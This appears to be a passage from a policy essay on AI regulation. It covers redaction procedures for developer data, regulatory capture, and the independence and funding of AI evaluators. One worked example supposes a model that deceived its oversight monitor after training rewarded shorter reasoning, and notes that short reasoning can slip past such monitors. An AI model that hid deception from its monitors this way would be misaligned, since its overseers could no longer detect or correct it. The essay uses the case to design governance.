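| | California's SB 53 | Toxic Substances Control Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the company gives reasons | When it publishes the redacted document | Usually when it submits the information |
| What it must show | A justification, as far as secrecy allows | That it has kept the information secret, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that competitors couldn't easily discover it by reverse engineering |
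| Who checks | Nobody routinely | The EPA, for most claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of other claims |
| If officials disagree | No set procedure | The company has 30 days to go to court before release |
| When secrecy ends | No set date | Usually after ten years, unless the company justifies an extension |

A company official must also certify that a claim to the EPA is true. If the company wants to hide a chemical's identity, it must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret part. AI developers could similarly be required to propose the most informative wording they can accept, so that readers get a vaguer sentence instead of a blacked-out one. The Act also generally leaves health and safety studies open to the public, much as Hattingh proposes for information about catastrophic risk.

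The Act's exemption for manufacturing processes would work badly for AI. Companies don't have to justify confidentiality claims about these processes, and the claims don't expire after ten years. A training method is an AI developer's manufacturing process, so the same exemption would cover many of the passages most likely to cause a dispute. For claims that do expire, ten years is too long, since a compute figure from 2026 will be of little use to a competitor in 2036. The first ten-year terms under the amended Act ended only in June 2026, so it's too early to judge how well expiry works in practice.

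### A procedure for disputed passages

The invented Office should send A the full draft of any report that uses A's data, so that A can check all of it for secrets. A could try to use this preview to negotiate the conclusions, so the Office should accept comments only on secrecy and factual errors, and publish a list of the changes it made after A read the draft.

A then has 14 days to mark the exact words it wants removed. For each passage, it states who could use the information and how, what it has done to keep the information secret, and when the secrecy should end, and it proposes replacement wording. An executive signs the claim. If A misses the deadline, the Office can publish everything except details that would endanger other people, such as instructions for an attack.

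The Office has seven days to accept each claim, paraphrase the passage or dispute the claim. Paraphrasing often works because readers may need to know that a safeguard failed but not the name of the software. The paraphrase must not make the finding sound milder. To check this, an analyst who hasn't seen the draft can read both versions of a passage and rate how serious each one sounds. If the ratings differ much, the Office should write a new paraphrase.

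A neutral decision-maker settles the remaining disputes within 14 days, so the whole process takes at most five weeks. Hattingh suggests the state Attorney General could review claims but also mentions an independent administrative body. An independent body is better in California, where the Attorney General may be suing the same developer. The decision-maker could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, neither of whom has worked for a developer or the Office in the past few years. Both would read the disputed passages on the Office's premises.

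Apollo's rule that OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable would be more convincing if a third party enforced it. A private evaluator's contract should therefore name that third party before work begins, since the two sides are unlikely to agree on one after a damaging discovery.

A should have to show that publication would cause specific harm. If A shows this, the decision-maker weighs the harm against readers' need for the information. A could ask a court to stop the release of a disputed passage, but the Office should publish the rest without waiting. Otherwise a developer could delay a whole report over a single number. If the report concerns an imminent danger, the Office should publish the conclusion at once and settle the details later.

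The report should state what kind of evidence is missing from each redacted passage and how that affects the conclusion. Suppose the Office is 90% confident that A's monitoring is inadequate, but the published evidence would support only about 60%. Giving both figures, even if they are rough, shows readers how much they have to take on trust. If they see only "some information has been removed", they can't know whether A cut a footnote or the main proof. Where even a description of the missing evidence would reveal the secret, the Office can give the decision-maker a sealed description and publish only the number of such redactions.

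Each claim should expire when the reason for it no longer applies. Launch dates can become public at the launch, and details of a flaw once every affected firm has had time to fix it. A training method could stay secret for two years, after which A would have to justify another two. The Office must make sure someone still holds the redacted text when the claim expires. California lets developers discard that text after five years, so it could be gone before a ten-year claim expires.

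### One finding at three levels of detail

Suppose the Office investigates the March 2027 incident, in which A's model deceived its monitor. It learns that A had begun rewarding the model for reasoning in fewer words, which made training cheaper. The monitor is a second AI model that reads this reasoning for signs of deception, so the change left it with less to read.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
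| Full | "From November 2026, A rewarded its model for shorter reasoning, which cut training costs by 30%. In 200 planted tests, the monitor that reads this reasoning caught 122 deceptive actions. It had caught 188 before the change." |
| Partial | "After A changed its training, its monitor missed between a third and a half of deceptive actions in planted tests. It had missed fewer than a tenth before." |
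| Minimal | "A's monitoring became less reliable, and the Office considers it inadequate." |

The full version shows B a way to cut training costs by 30% and shows an attacker that short reasoning can get past the monitor. Readers can calculate that the monitor caught 61% of the deceptive actions, down from 94%. With 200 tests, the margin of error on the lower figure is about seven percentage points, so chance can't explain the fall. Readers can also ask whether the planted tests resembled real deception.

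From the partial version, B learns that some change in training weakened the monitor, but not which change or how much money it saved. An attacker learns that the monitor misses a lot, which could be dangerous until A repairs the monitor. Readers can still see that the failure was large and followed A's own decision, but they can't check whether the change caused it, because A may have altered something else in the same month.

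The minimal version keeps almost everything from competitors and attackers, but also from everyone else. Its wording could equally describe a fall from 94% to 92%, and it leaves out A's responsibility. It would also serve the interests of an Office captured by the developers it regulates.

The Office should publish the partial version once A has repaired the monitor, and the minimal version immediately if the repair will take months. It should say that it removed the description of the training change at A's request, that its conclusion doesn't depend on that description, and that readers can't check the cause without it. The full version should follow in two years unless A can justify a longer delay.

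A two-year redaction may be too long, because other developers could adopt the same method in that time and weaken their own monitors. The Office could advise all of them to repeat their monitoring tests after any change in training. That advice wouldn't reveal A's method, but a busy developer might ignore it because it doesn't mention shorter reasoning. If another developer's monitor began to fail in the same way, the decision-maker should reconsider the redaction early, because keeping A's cheaper method secret would then put other companies' users at risk.

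## Keeping the receiving body independent of the firms

The Office could follow every step of the redaction procedure and still choose the mildest wording about A's monitoring, because its analysts need A's help next quarter or hope to work there next year. This kind of capture can develop through the routine work of obtaining and interpreting a firm's data.

### Access that a firm can withdraw

An evaluator that works by agreement with a developer needs the developer to invite it back. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that the developer won't invite them back unless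 their report is glowing.

Gyges makes a similar case against METR, which Anthropic can dismiss. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. However, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, and a fully captured evaluator would probably not have done that. Readers still can't see criticism that an evaluator drops before publication.

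A private evaluator could ask for a three-year contract that the developer can end only for a serious breach that an arbitrator has confirmed. If the evaluator turned out to be mediocre, the developer would then have to keep it for up to three years.

The Office is better protected, because the law entitles it to the data whether or not A liked the last report. However, A may challenge some requests in court, and officials may still fail to use their legal powers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim concluded that they had deferred too much to the banks and so had looked less hard for problems, even though the banks had no power to remove them.

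### Letting the firm explain its own evidence

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a regulator can come to depend on a firm's engineers. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, together killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had long let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

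During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

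Another official review, by an advisory committee the Transportation Secretary appointed, was more favorable. In January 2020 it called the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The two crashes show that a regulator can lose track of a dangerous change when the people who understand it work for the manufacturer. But American aviation had been very safe under delegation for years, so two crashes can't establish that delegation is worse on average than doing all the work in-house.

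The Office needs enough engineers of its own to notice when an explanation from A doesn't make sense. Six engineers at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 15% of a $20 million budget, and would probably earn more than their managers. Every quarter, they should recalculate one of A's important figures from the raw logs without A's help. If they can't, the Office knows it has been relying on A's account.

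The receiving body's ability to choose the questions matters as much as its ability to understand the answers. Apollo Research published principles in September 2026 that centre embedded evaluations on specific claims, with public reports on each. This makes it harder to give vague conclusions, but a developer that writes the claims can leave out its weakest point. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own criteria and change the scope when a new problem appears.

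### Too much information

A firm can also overwhelm a regulator by sending it too much information. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, or risk losing in court, and there is no penalty for sending thousands of unnecessary pages. Groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to follow the argument. Officials are left with the industry's version of the facts, even if every page is accurate.

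Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing each rule, the agency had an average of 84 recorded informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also submitted about four-fifths of the formal comments. Industry dominated the discussion by these counts, but they can't show that the volume of contacts and comments changed the rules, because companies also had information about their factories that nobody else had.

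The problem could be worse for an AI regulator because a developer can have a model write as many pages as it likes. If developer A submits 100,000 pages and the four analysts assigned to it each read 200 pages a day, they will need 125 working days, or about two quarters, to finish, and A's next quarterly submission will arrive before then.

The Office can set a page limit, require an index, and make an executive certify that the summary mentions every fact likely to change the Office's decision. A would keep the remaining material for inspection. A can use the page limit as an excuse for omitting something important, so the Office should let A exceed it with a one-page explanation.

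A contact register would let outsiders repeat Wagner's count. Staff would record every meeting, call and private message with a developer, including who took part and what they discussed. The Office could publish the number of contacts each quarter and the details a year later, since publishing the details immediately might reveal an investigation. Engineers will probably speak less freely once they know about the register, so it should list the subjects discussed and leave exact words to the analysts' confidential notes.

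Firm A can afford fifty people to deal with the Office, while firm D may have two. Equal treatment means giving both the same page limit, deadlines and time to argue against a draft finding. The Office can still inspect A more, because A uses half of the four firms' computing power and probably poses more risk. D will find the same paperwork harder, and could reasonably ask for a shorter form if its models are less capable.

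### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 of these plants in 2013. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

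Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. The reformed system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants in it reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid. Judgements about an AI model's intentions are also often impossible to check against a number, as a second engineer can do with a pollution reading.

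AI evaluation in late 2026 still resembles the system that the Gujarat researchers replaced, at least in who makes the choice.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Can it compel data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Donors supplied its 2025 income from AI developers' staff | No |
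| EU AI Office | EU law | Public funds | Yes |

Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Its arrangement with Accenture doesn't clearly meet this standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

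Part of Accenture may depend on Anthropic much more than the company as a whole does. If all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest went to Accenture over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Managers there could lose a much larger share of their business if Anthropic went elsewhere.

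METR is better protected against losing a single client because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the first of two essays, traces the ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties show how companies and donors could influence evaluators, but Bak-Coleman's case would be stronger with an example of a softened finding. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could also push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions.

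Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of useful disclosure. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal money and 6% from OpenAI employees', all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026. Readers of its work on OpenAI can therefore see that a competitor's staff gave more than OpenAI's own staff did. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluating that developer. Apollo Research also says it won't accept work that would misrepresent its results. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, so an evaluator could meet it even if its main donor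 owned a large part of the developer being evaluated.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't go from auditor to auditor until it finds a lenient one. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms. The Gujarat results support going further. Developers could pay into a pool, and a public body could pick the evaluator at random from a qualified list. Random selection might assign a biology specialist to judge a company's cybersecurity, so the list would need a separate section for each specialty, some of which might contain only two names.

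### A levy that firms cannot adjust

A public regulator can also come to depend on one firm's money. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw US savings banks, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. According to a Senate investigation, Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Savings banks could also move to another regulator by changing their charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites a congressional finding that delayed corrective action by regulators who disagreed contributed greatly to Washington Mutual's failure in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency.

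For the invented Office's levy, the legislature should instead fix a budget of $20 million a year for five years and divide it among the firms in proportion to their audited revenue, which they can't easily understate. Suppose the revenue shares match the shares of computing power. A would then pay $10 million, B $6 million, C $3 million and D $1 million. If A left the country, the other three would have to cover the full $20 million, and D's bill would double. A reserve of one year's budget would ease the increase, though the firms would have to pay for that too.

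New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, already charges the firms it regulates for its running costs. Setting an agency's budget for five years reduces the legislature's control, because legislators can't quickly cut the agency's funding if it wastes money.

### Hopes of a job, and what industry hires bring

Bank regulators and banks often exchange staff, which gives researchers many careers to study. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used publicly available CVs to follow people between US bank regulators and private employers. They found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If examiners earned jobs by going easy on banks, more of them should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak. The pattern suggests instead that banks wanted staff who understood the rules and regulators wanted staff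 who understood banks. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that financial firms became less risky, on several measures, after hiring a former regulator.

Research on credit rating agencies is less comforting. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies. Private AI evaluators probably resemble rating analysts more than bank examiners, because they work in small teams that each publish a judgement on a single company, and that company may want to hire them.

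According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, KPMG obtained secret lists of which of its audits would be examined by the body that inspects US accounting firms. Some came from a former inspector KPMG had hired, and some from an inspector seeking a job there. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would have secrets just as useful to the firms it inspected.

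Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The Office should require staff to report any job discussion with a developer within a day and to stop work on that developer at once. A colleague should then review the staff member's decisions from the previous year. This rule will sometimes remove the best analyst in the middle of an investigation, and a few people will not report an offer.

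Hiring from industry brings knowledge that the Office can't easily get elsewhere. A former employee of A may know that A's engineers record failed tests in a separate log, which would take an outsider months to discover. But people hired from industry may also sympathize with it. Prachi Mishra and Ariell Reshef examined central bank governors' careers from 1970 to 2011 and found that countries deregulated finance more under governors who had worked in it, although governments that wanted deregulation may have chosen such governors. The Office could bar A's former employees from deciding its conclusions about A for their first two years, while still letting them explain A's systems to colleagues.

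### What alternating bank examiners showed

US law created something close to an experiment on regulators' leniency. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, and the banks can't choose who comes next. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that both supervisors gave the same bank. The ratings cover capital, management and four other subjects. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the original sample as banks with less than $10 billion in assets, from 1996 to 2010.

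Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, so the federal examiners were probably not just being harsh.

The choice of remedy depends on the reasons for the leniency. The abstract of a January 2012 version attributed part of the variation between states to capture by the industry. By April 2013, Agarwal and colleagues put most weight on concern for the local economy, especially unemployment, and on shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An AI regulator could be lenient with A for equally respectable reasons, for example because A employs thousands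 of people nearby.

The results give only modest support for rotation. Supervision became more lenient when the two supervisors began to alternate instead of both examining banks in every period. Banks also seemed to improve their reported figures as a federal examination approached. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), which uses the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis, starts from the idea that banks identified as troubled early are likely to get more scrutiny throughout. If so, a lenient first examiner could affect a bank's treatment for years. The Office should therefore change its examiners at unannounced times and have two people separately judge the most discretionary questions in the same quarter.

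Rotation also conflicts with secrecy, because an analyst who moves from A's team to B's brings A's secrets. Suppose analysts spend three years on a team and one year on public research before joining another. To keep 16 people on the four teams, the Office would need about 22 in the rotation, which is everyone it has except the two analysts who compare all four firms. A two-year wait, which suits people who have seen a training method, would raise the number to 27. The Office would then have to hire more analysts, or rotate team leaders and leave most specialists where they are.

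### A reviewer who can see everything

Bank ratings are confidential, so only researchers with special access to data could have discovered that state supervisors were more lenient. The four who did weren't complete outsiders. In early 2012, two of them worked at Federal Reserve banks, as the address on a comment letter from state supervisors shows (CSBS (2012)), and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors that the study found to be tougher. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a reviewer with no connection to either side would have been more convincing.

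Britain has used such a reviewer for its terrorism laws. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a barrister in private practice, has security clearance to read secret files and reports to Parliament. A similar reviewer for the Office should be able to read every submission, draft, contact record and redaction claim on the Office's premises. The legislature should appoint the reviewer for a single six-year term, because a reviewer hoping for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

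The reviewer could check for favouritism by comparing how often the Office acted on serious warnings about A and about the other three developers. If it acted on 8 of 40 warnings about A and 18 of 40 about the others, a gap that large would occur by chance only two or three times in a hundred. A's problems may have been less serious, so the reviewer should also ask an expert to judge 20 of the files with the developer's name and the Office's decision removed, although specialists will still recognise some developers.

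The reviewer is one more person who could leak confidential data, and could also become sympathetic to the Office after six years of reading its files. Publishing the review's methods and the number of decisions the reviewer disagreed with would help outsiders notice this bias, at little risk to the firms.

### Pressure from political leaders

A regulator can be independent of the firms and still serve a president or minister. A government might protect firm A because it wants a national champion, or order an investigation of firm C because its chief executive criticised the government. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants to build up Europe's AI industry. Private evaluators are less exposed to this pressure, which is one of the better arguments for keeping some of them.

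Secure funding gives a regulator little protection against a hostile leader. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't put pressure on it through the annual budget. But in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 a new acting director told staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau would not take its next payment. The inspectors general who review agencies are vulnerable too. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

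Where the constitution allows it, the Office's head should have a fixed term and lose the job only for misconduct or incapacity. This would make it harder for voters to remove a head who is merely bad at the job. A more modest rule would work in more countries. Any instruction from a political leader about a named developer, including a request for a milder report on A, would have to be written and signed. The Office would send a copy to the outside reviewer the same day and publish it within a year. Ministers could still set general policy, such as how much risk the Office should tolerate from models used internally.
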